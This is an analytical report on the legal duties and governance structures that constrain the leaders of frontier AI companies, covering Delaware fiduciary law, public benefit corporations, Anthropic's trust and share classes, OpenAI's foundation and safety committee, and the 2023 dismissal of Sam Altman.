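People who believe in a strict duty to maximise profit often cite eBay v. Newmark, a 2010 Court of Chancery decision about craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, held most of the shares and had little interest in making more money from the site. eBay owned about 28%. After eBay launched a competing site in the United States, Newmark and Buckmaster took three measures against it. They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute eBay's holding if it bought more shares. They offered new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist the first right to buy their stock. They also staggered the directors' terms, which kept eBay from electing a director on its own.

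Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as a way to preserve craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths. Chancellor William Chandler wrote that he could not accept, as a justification for the pill, a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" sought not to maximise the company's value for its stockholders. He struck down the pill and the share offer but let the staggered terms stand.

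Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for advertisements, and its owners kept most of them free. His ruling prevents controlling stockholders of an ordinary corporation from using defensive measures against a minority stockholder while openly disclaiming any benefit to stockholders. It does not oblige a board to take every opportunity for profit. An AI company's board that justified a delay solely as a benefit to humanity, at the stockholders' expense, would take a legal risk that it could avoid by also explaining how the delay served the company.

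### Why a reasoned safety delay would normally survive a suit

Suppose the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation postpone a finished model for six months because testers have found that it can break into hospital networks. The delay costs billions of dollars in sales, and a stockholder sues. The claim belongs to the corporation, which suffered the loss. The stockholder must therefore either have asked the board to bring it or explain in detail why the directors could not judge such a request impartially.

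The stockholder then has to overcome the business judgment rule. The directors can produce the test results, a record of their discussion of alternatives and an estimate of the cost. They have no obvious personal interest in the company earning less. They can also give ordinary commercial reasons for waiting, such as avoiding lawsuits from victims, the loss of nervous customers and harsher regulation. Even a fear of global catastrophe is a commercial reason, because a catastrophe would destroy the stockholders' investment.

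The stockholder would have a better chance if the directors had asked for no evidence, or if a director who had pushed for the delay owned part of a competitor. A leader who wanted to give up frontier AI for good would be in a weaker legal position than one who wanted a six-month delay. Closing a profitable business is hard to describe as good for its owners, and dissolving a Delaware corporation generally requires a stockholder vote. But companies often abandon products and research programmes, and courts treat those choices as business judgments too.

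### Alphabet, Meta and xAI's parent

Alphabet and Meta are ordinary Delaware corporations, so these rules apply to them directly. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported that some Meta investors sued in Delaware in autumn 2026 to block a stock restructuring that they say would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in shares and keep control.

In an earlier suit against Meta, McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), a stockholder who also owned shares in many other companies argued that Meta's directors had harmed the rest of his portfolio by pursuing Meta's profits at the expense of the wider economy. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company. Alphabet's and Meta's boards may therefore consider harm to outsiders where doing so helps the company in the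 long run, but a stockholder cannot sue them merely for putting the company's value ahead of everyone else's welfare.

xAI's parent is SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought it in early 2026. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, when Musk was publicly attacking Delaware's judges. In 2025 Texas wrote the business judgment presumption into its statutes for listed companies. A plaintiff there must show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Texas also lets a listed company refuse suits on its behalf by stockholders who own less than a chosen share, up to 3%. SpaceX's stock offering in June 2026 valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and 3% of that is more than $50 billion. Musk would therefore have even less reason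 than Zuckerberg or Pichai to fear a suit over a delay.

Leaders have some say over which state's law applies to them. Investors who challenged one company's move from Delaware to Nevada argued that Nevada's more permissive law would give the company's controlling stockholder, Gregory Maffei, and its directors a special benefit by reducing their exposure to future suits. The Court of Chancery let the case proceed on that theory. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, finding that, on the facts alleged, the move gave Maffei and the directors no such material benefit, according to the Delaware law firm Morris James (2026).

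### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation, or PBC, in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company with stockholders that differs from an ordinary corporation mainly in what its directors must consider. The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

Under section 362, the company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

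Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit. The section does not rank these interests or assign them weights, so a board could decide that a safety delay is worth a billion dollars or that it is not worth a million.

Section 365(b) treats directors who have struck a balance as having met their duties to the corporation and its stockholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve. Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest. If they have no conflict, a failure to balance properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides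 otherwise.

Under Section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less than 2%. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) put Anthropic's expected value at listing at more than $1.4 trillion. At $1.4 trillion, 2% would be $28 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and many investment funds could meet it. Members of the public who fear that Anthropic is endangering them cannot sue under this section unless they own enough shares.

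Judges have had few chances to apply these rules. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery issued its first written decision on directors' duties when control of a PBC changes hands, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). The case, Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park, involved MPower, which lends to international students. MPower was short of cash and accepted $20 million from two existing lenders, who in return could convert about $109 million of debt into shares at roughly $2.25 each. Investors had valued the shares at $15.50 in 2021, according to the National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms- PBC Directors Need Not Maximize Shareholder Value*. Full conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company.

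Other stockholders sued, saying that the directors should have found a better deal. The court held that the *Revlon* duty to get the best price does not apply to a PBC, because a board that cared only about price could not balance three interests. It then dismissed the case under section 365(b). The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors who approved the deal were disinterested, and their complaint addressed only the search for a better price, not the other two interests. The judge left open whether a stricter standard than ordinary business judgment might apply to future sales of this kind.

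If directors can accept a steep dilution of their stockholders on these terms, they can probably postpone a model. But the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) that considered the risks and chose to build as fast as possible would have much the same defence under the statute as one that chose to wait. The PBC form therefore gives a worried chief executive legal room to slow down, but it does not make it harder for an unworried one to build quickly.

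A PBC can also become an ordinary corporation again fairly easily, by amending its charter. EIN Presswire's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* reports that only four of the nineteen publicly traded PBCs up to the end of 2023 required a supermajority vote to drop PBC status or change the stated benefit. The study excluded PBCs that listed by merging with a shell company.

### What Anthropic told its investors

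On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing. On the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), it says it must balance the three interests listed in the statute, and calls its share and governance structure "novel". Anthropic was more explicit in its earlier filing documents, which CNA described in September. It told investors that the law protects its directors if they make informed, disinterested decisions after considering all three interests, and warned that the board might not resolve conflicts among those interests in the stockholders' favour.

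Anyone who buys the shares after such a warning will find it hard to complain that the company gave up some revenue for safety. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The Irish Times that the company would choose safety over profit. He approved of this but thought it might deter some investors.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", among nearly 100 pages of risk factors that the Los Angeles Times examined. The warning is weak evidence of what Amodei believes, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later claims that they misled investors, and lawyers tend to include even remote ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound like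 a normal company. Anthropic has told investors that it may put safety before their returns. On Mowshowitz's reading, it also tells them that its business depends on moving quickly, because it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". A legal right to forgo returns shows little about a company's leader until he has to decide whether to use it.

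### The stricter rule at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit arm. In an October 2025 recapitalisation, it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

OpenAI agreed to a rule that goes well beyond the usual balancing duty. Its signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) says that the charter of its public benefit corporation would require directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and that they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department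 of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same rule among the conditions for Delaware's consent.

A charter can change directors' duties in this way because section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law gives a board its powers "except as may be otherwise provided" in that law or in the charter, as Mondaq explains. On other questions, such as pricing or office leases, OpenAI's directors still balance the three interests listed in section 365.

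The nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Under the California agreement, people who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, so that they understand they serve the mission rather than private interests. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute about the agreement. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her office describes as "all of humanity". The public therefore has a legal representative in OpenAI's case, whereas under the ordinary PBC rules only stockholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance interests.

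*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the opposing campaign Not For Private Gain, called the result inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but accepted that the final terms were a substantial improvement on the original proposal, especially because of the rule on safety and security decisions.

If OpenAI's board is deciding whether a model is safe to release, Altman cannot truthfully say that a duty to stockholders compels him to release it. But the California agreement does not define "safety and security issue". Withholding a model that can attack computer networks clearly qualifies, but doubling spending on chips may not, even if it does more to speed up the race. The mission also allows haste, since a director could sincerely believe that humanity will benefit if OpenAI builds powerful AI first.

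The rule also makes restraint harder to interpret. OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model in late September 2026 because of security concerns, according to CNA. Altman may have been frightened, but the law also required the directors to disregard the lost revenue, so the decision is weaker evidence of his beliefs than the same decision would be at an ordinary corporation.

### Musk v. OpenAI

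The best-known lawsuit about duties at a frontier AI company accused its leaders of seeking too much profit. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. He sued in 2024, saying it had misled him and then created a for-profit arm that enriched executives such as Altman and Brockman, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Two claims against OpenAI and its co-founders went to the jury: breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping gains that in fairness they should not have kept). A further claim accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach.

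After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They found that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, which put his suit outside the three-year limit. The verdict was advisory, and the claim against Microsoft ended without a separate decision, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported.

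Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed both claims as untimely. She told the court there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or whether a nonprofit's directors may let commercial aims set the pace of its research. Neither OpenAI's supporters nor its critics can therefore cite the case as a ruling on whether its commercial turn betrayed that mission. The private messages and testimony from the trial are better evidence of what individuals believed than the verdict is.

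### When the duty points towards caution

Directors can also breach their duties by paying too little attention to danger. The rule comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had allegedly made illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. The Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that gives them the information they need to oversee the company. Later decisions made this part of the duty of loyalty. Directors are liable if they make no real attempt to create such a system, or have one and knowingly ignore what it reports.

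For years plaintiffs almost never won these cases. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) improved their chances. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety, and that warnings known to managers never reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, food safety was central to its business, and the court expected directors to make a genuine effort to monitor it. In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. In 2023 it held in a case about McDonald's that officers also have a duty of oversight.

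An AI company whose leaders warn of catastrophe would struggle to argue that safety is a side issue. Amodei's and Altman's public statements could become evidence in a lawsuit that their boards knew of the danger. A director who fears such a suit has a personal reason to ask for safety reports and to take bad ones seriously, whatever the chief executive believes about risk.

The duty of oversight puts only modest pressure on directors, however, because a plaintiff has to show bad faith, and poor judgment is not enough. Judges have also been more willing to apply the duty to breaches of law, such as food-safety or aviation rules, than to business risks a board knowingly accepts. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages because it concerned business risk. A board that receives regular briefings on dangerous capabilities,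 discusses them and then approves the next model has probably met its duty, so the law gives directors more reason to monitor the risk than to slow down.

### How much of the racing the law explains

Legal scholars disagree about what directors of ordinary corporations owe their stockholders. Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, argued in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015) that directors must make stockholders' welfare their only end, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to it. He pointed out that only stockholders can elect directors and sue them. The law firm Dechert (2026), which represented one of the lenders in *Drakes Landing*, likewise wrote that directors of a traditional Delaware corporation must act for the ultimate benefit of its stockholders.

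In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, argued that managers choose to maximise share prices and have no legal duty to do so, because the business judgment rule lets directors pursue almost any lawful purpose. Dodge v. Ford Motor Company (1919), a case that believers in the duty like to quote, partly supports each side. Michigan's highest court wrote that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered Henry Ford to pay a large dividend, but it also refused to stop him from spending heavily on a new factory that some stockholders opposed.

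Strine is more accurate about what Delaware's judges say directors are for, and *eBay* supports him, but Stout is more accurate about what a stockholder can make directors do. Their disagreement hardly matters for a safety delay of a few months, because on either view directors can say the delay protects the company's long-term value. It matters more if a leader of Alphabet or Meta wants to stop for good and admits that stockholders will lose money. At Anthropic, that leader would have the PBC statute as a defence. At OpenAI, the directors would have to ignore the stockholders' loss if the question concerned safety.

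The law therefore explains little of why AI companies race. If it were the only constraint, a chief executive's discretion over a delay would be close to 1, and continuing would favour "unworried" by about 3.2 to 1 in the invented example from the previous section. Some chief executives may sincerely believe that their duty is stricter than the one courts enforce, perhaps because cautious lawyers have told them it is, and that belief would still influence what they do. But it is a poor excuse for a leader who can ask the company's lawyers what a court would do.

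OpenAI's history suggests that companies face stronger pressures than directors' legal duties. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for stockholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes. He was chief executive again five days later, after Microsoft, venture capitalists and the company's staff campaigned for his return.

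## Who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive

In most companies the directors can dismiss the chief executive, so the chief executive's security depends on who chooses the directors. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, xAI's parent, have enough votes to choose their own directors. Two founders who no longer manage Alphabet choose its board. At Anthropic, a trust picks most of the directors and the seven founders control the election of the rest. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board. A formal power of dismissal can be much weaker in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

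### Meta, xAI and Alphabet

A company can issue shares that carry different numbers of votes, which lets founders sell most of the company and still control it. Among companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

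Most of Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry ten votes each, so he holds about 60% of the votes although he owns less than 15% of the company. He also chairs the board. If Meta's directors blocked a model he wanted to release, or tried to make him release one he wanted to withhold, he could elect new directors at the next annual meeting.

Zuckerberg's voting control has left Meta's other stockholders with little power over him. Activists spent years raising children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. But in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

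Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, is in a similar position. Press reports before the company's stock market listing put his share of the votes at nearly 80%. According to The Straits Times, the listing concentrated power with him. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has a body like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI committee that can halt a release.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, holds a tiny fraction, so he keeps his job as long as their board wants him. Demis Hassabis ranked below Pichai even while running Google DeepMind. Pichai could reverse a decision by Hassabis to hold back a model, and so could Alphabet's board and, ultimately, Page and Brin.

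The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Hassabis and other DeepMind leaders had negotiated with Google for years for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, and that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. The failed talks are evidence that Hassabis did not have the final say, and this evidence doesn't depend on his own remarks about what he would have done if he had, which could be self-serving.

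### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic divides control among more people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
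| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Class F always carries 50.1%, so the holders of Class A have at most 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic sells. The founders need Class F to keep control because each owns only roughly 1.4% of Anthropic, and the seven together own about 10%. These estimates combine the holdings that Financial Express lists with Lichtenberg's report that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never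 had extra votes before.

Dario Amodei does not control the founders' share alone. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A founder who quits, sells too many shares or is removed for cause can lose their place in the group. The arrangement ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

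Under this voting rule, if the other six founders each voted for or against a proposal at random, Amodei's vote would decide the outcome only when they split three to three. That happens in 20 of the 64 possible combinations, or 31% of the time, so *d*, managerial discretion, would be 0.31. If his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, always voted with him, their two votes would be decisive when two or three of the other five founders were on their side. That happens in 20 of 32 combinations, or 63% of the time.

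The seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, so they probably agree on most questions rather than voting at random. When they agree, Amodei gets what he wants whether or not his vote was needed, and an outsider cannot tell his preference from the group's. The calculation also covers only stockholder votes, and stockholders do not vote on whether to train or release a model.

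#### How the trust could remove Amodei

The Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of trustees with no financial stake in the company. At the time of the filing, four of its five seats were held by Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than for AI safety.

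The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and would have to act through the board. The trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The other three are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director elected by the Class F and Class A holders. If the trust's four directors agreed, they could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei. If they refused, the trust could replace them with people who would.

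This majority depends on every one of its members. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the listing, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant. The remaining six directors could split three to three, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so Amodei could apparently have cast the deciding vote on whether he kept his job. The trust could prevent this by filling the seat.

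Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. That would make the employees' Class E shares more important than the phrase "limited matters" suggests. Before the listing, the main worry was investors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could terminate the arrangement. loops found no such provision in the charter, which required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock. loops inferred that the power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Outsiders cannot tell how secure the trust's majority is until they can see the thresholds for overruling it.

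If the override works as Mowshowitz describes, Amodei would need the support of three other founders and enough of the staff to defeat an attempt by the trust to remove him. That would be a substantial defence for a popular leader, but it would not help one who had lost the staff's support, for example by proposing to shut down the company's main research programme.

#### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

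*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees cannot halt a release, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. Executives decide when to launch a model, and the board supervises them. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL. The trust chose both men.

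Amodei probably has a good deal of say over releases day to day, subject to a board that he and his sister Daniela sit on but do not control. Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from making that committee fully independent because the trust counts as a controlling stockholder. The audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors.

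### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

Since the October 2025 recapitalisation, the OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit, has appointed the directors of the company that builds and sells the models. A majority of those directors can dismiss Altman, who has no special voting shares. If they refuse, the foundation can replace them.

The two boards overlap so heavily that the foundation may provide little outside check. When the recapitalisation closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under the terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, this committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

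The committee can stop a release but cannot order one, so its veto does not explain why Altman would approve a release despite being worried. Suppose OpenAI releases a model only if both Altman and the committee approve, and the committee approves with probability *c* whatever Altman believes. With the invented numbers used earlier, the chance of a release is 0.30 × *c* if he is worried and 0.95 × *c* if he is not. The *c* cancels when one is divided by the other, so a release still favours "unworried" by 3.2 to 1, the same ratio as if Altman alone decided.

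A committee that can block releases offers another explanation for restraint. If Altman alone decided, a delay would be 14 times as likely if he were worried as if he were not (0.70 against 0.05). If the committee approves only 80% of releases, those chances rise to 0.76 and 0.24. A delay is then only 3.2 times as likely under a worried leader, so it is weaker evidence that he is worried. The committee's power to block releases does not explain why a worried leader would keep going. His excuse would have to be that other people would have overruled or removed him if he had tried to stop.

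The 2025 terms may not last. One commentator told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement, because Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the only time the board of a leading AI company has removed its chief executive against his will. The board belonged to the nonprofit that then controlled all of OpenAI, and it had nine members at the start of that year. Three left, and the other six could not agree on replacements. The six were Altman, chairman Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

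The directors' complaint was mostly about honesty. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

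On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to reverse the decision. The directors negotiated with Altman, but on Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

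On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed at first, and the number soon passed 700. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. They also claimed the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

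Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman had to accept an outside investigation and the loss of his and Brockman's board seats. Microsoft received a non-voting seat on the board.

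The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and denied that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had caused it. The firm found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board that month. Toner's account gives safety a larger role than the summary does, though her main complaint was also that the board could not trust what Altman told it.

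#### Why the directors' legal power was not enough

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no stockholder could vote them out. But a board has authority only over what the company owns and the people who choose to work there. If the employees had left for Microsoft, the directors would have kept control of the company's office and software, but the research would have continued at Microsoft.

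This put even a director who cared only about safety in a bad position. If the board held firm, it could lose any influence over Altman and most of the people who knew how to build the models, because they would then work for a listed company with no nonprofit in charge. Giving in would at least let it negotiate for an investigation and some independent directors. Destroying OpenAI might have been consistent with the mission if it had slowed AI down, but moving its staff to a richer company probably would not have slowed it.

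The employees' threat to leave was credible mainly because Microsoft had offered them jobs. They also had money at stake, since the company was worth more than $80 billion and they "held valuable equity" in it, as TIME reported. The number who would have moved is unknown, because signing a letter alongside almost all of one's colleagues is much easier than changing employers. But the directors might have given in even if they expected to lose only a few dozen senior researchers rather than all 700 employees.

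That same week, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its top lawyer, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME. Anthropic's legal position is different from OpenAI's, but its trust would face the same practical problem if its directors dismissed Amodei and the staff preferred him. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to overrule their board, but if Mowshowitz is right about the override, Anthropic's employees and founders could together overrule theirs by voting.

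One proposal for making Anthropic's trust more credible is for Amodei to tell staff in advance that he would not manoeuvre against the board or the trustees if they tried to remove him, and that employees should not undermine them either. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, but he would lose some support if he broke it publicly.

#### Was Altman constrained or stronger than his board?

Four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman in an afternoon in November 2023, which could not have happened to Zuckerberg or Musk. He got his job back because Microsoft and the staff wanted him, and he had to give up his board seat for several months. But the directors who opposed him left. A board that remembers this will hesitate to dismiss him again, so he probably has more discretion today than the company's documents suggest.

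How much OpenAI's conduct reveals about Altman's beliefs depends on whether he could have slowed the company down. The crisis is better evidence that he could keep his job than that he could have done this. His supporters wanted a leader who would grow the company. Investors expected a return, and employees were about to sell shares at a high price. If he had been dismissed for trying to halt the training of new models, Nadella would have had much less reason to offer him a laboratory, and fewer people would have signed the letter calling for his return.

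Altman therefore probably had more freedom to carry on than to stop, because the people who would have backed him in carrying on would have resisted a halt. His victory is evidence only of his freedom to carry on, so critics are wrong to cite it as proof that he can do whatever he likes. The episode makes his defenders' claim that he was constrained more plausible, but it doesn't show that constraint explains his conduct, and there is no public evidence that he tried to slow the company down in 2023 and failed.

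The dismissal is also a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. The directors dismissed the chief executive over doubts about his honesty and explained their decision badly. Staff might have reacted differently if they had been shown frightening test results.

### When a board's decision matches nobody's beliefs

Even if a board is fully in control, its decision may be a poor guide to what its members think. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, which they called the discursive dilemma, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Majority votes on a set of connected questions can contradict one another even when each voter's answers are consistent.

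Three directors deciding whether to delay a model might agree that the company should do so if and only if the model is dangerous and a delay would reduce the danger.

| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Would a delay reduce the danger? | Should the company delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brandt | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

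Brandt is frightened by the test results but expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model within weeks. Costa thinks the testers have exaggerated. If the chair has the directors vote on each of the two reasons and lets those votes settle the decision, both reasons pass two to one and the company delays, although Brandt and Costa both oppose a delay. If the chair instead puts the delay itself to a vote, it loses two to one and the company releases the model, although two of the three directors think it is dangerous.

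An outsider who concluded from that release that the board considered the model safe would be wrong about most of the directors. A majority believes that the model is dangerous, a majority believes that waiting would help, and a majority believes that the company should not wait, but no director holds all three views.

Suppose a delay must also meet a third condition, that the company can afford it, and each of the three directors rejects a different condition. Each condition still passes by two votes to one. A board that votes on each condition separately will then delay the model, even though every director opposes the delay.

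List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. When questions are connected as they are here, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual opinions, treats all members equally, and treats all propositions in the same way. To get that guarantee, a group must drop at least one of these conditions. It can treat some questions as more basic than others, as the vote on reasons does, or stop treating its members equally and let one person decide.

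The second solution describes Meta and SpaceX fairly well. If Zuckerberg settles a question himself, the company's decision at least follows from one person's beliefs and values. At Anthropic and OpenAI, where a leader has to persuade directors whom other people appointed, a decision may combine one director's fear with another's doubts about whether waiting would help. Whoever sets the agenda also has power over the outcome. In the three-director example, the chair decides whether the model is released by choosing what the directors vote on.

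The example shows what can happen, but not how often. Boards usually discuss a matter until they reach a consensus, and few vote separately on their reasons. Someone with the minutes could often work out what each director thought, but outsiders hardly ever see an AI company's board minutes.

### The leaders ranked by discretion

The ranking below covers power inside the company to slow down or stop, because inferring a chief executive's beliefs from the company's conduct assumes that a worried chief executive would have used that power. The top two are close, and the order of the middle three is a matter of judgement.

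| Rank | Leader | Who can remove him | Main reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elon Musk (SpaceX, including xAI) | In practice, nobody without his consent | Dominant voting power and the post of chief executive |
| 2 | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | In practice, nobody without his consent | About 60% of the votes, and he chairs the board |
| 3 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | A board majority, which the trust elects | Founder with wide daily control, but only one of seven votes on the founders' share |
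| 4 | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | No controlling shares, but strong support from staff and investors when he wants to grow |
| 5 | Sundar Pichai (Alphabet) | The board, which Page and Brin can elect | Runs the whole company as a hired manager |
| 6 | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Pichai and those above him | Ran a division, and no longer manages it day to day |

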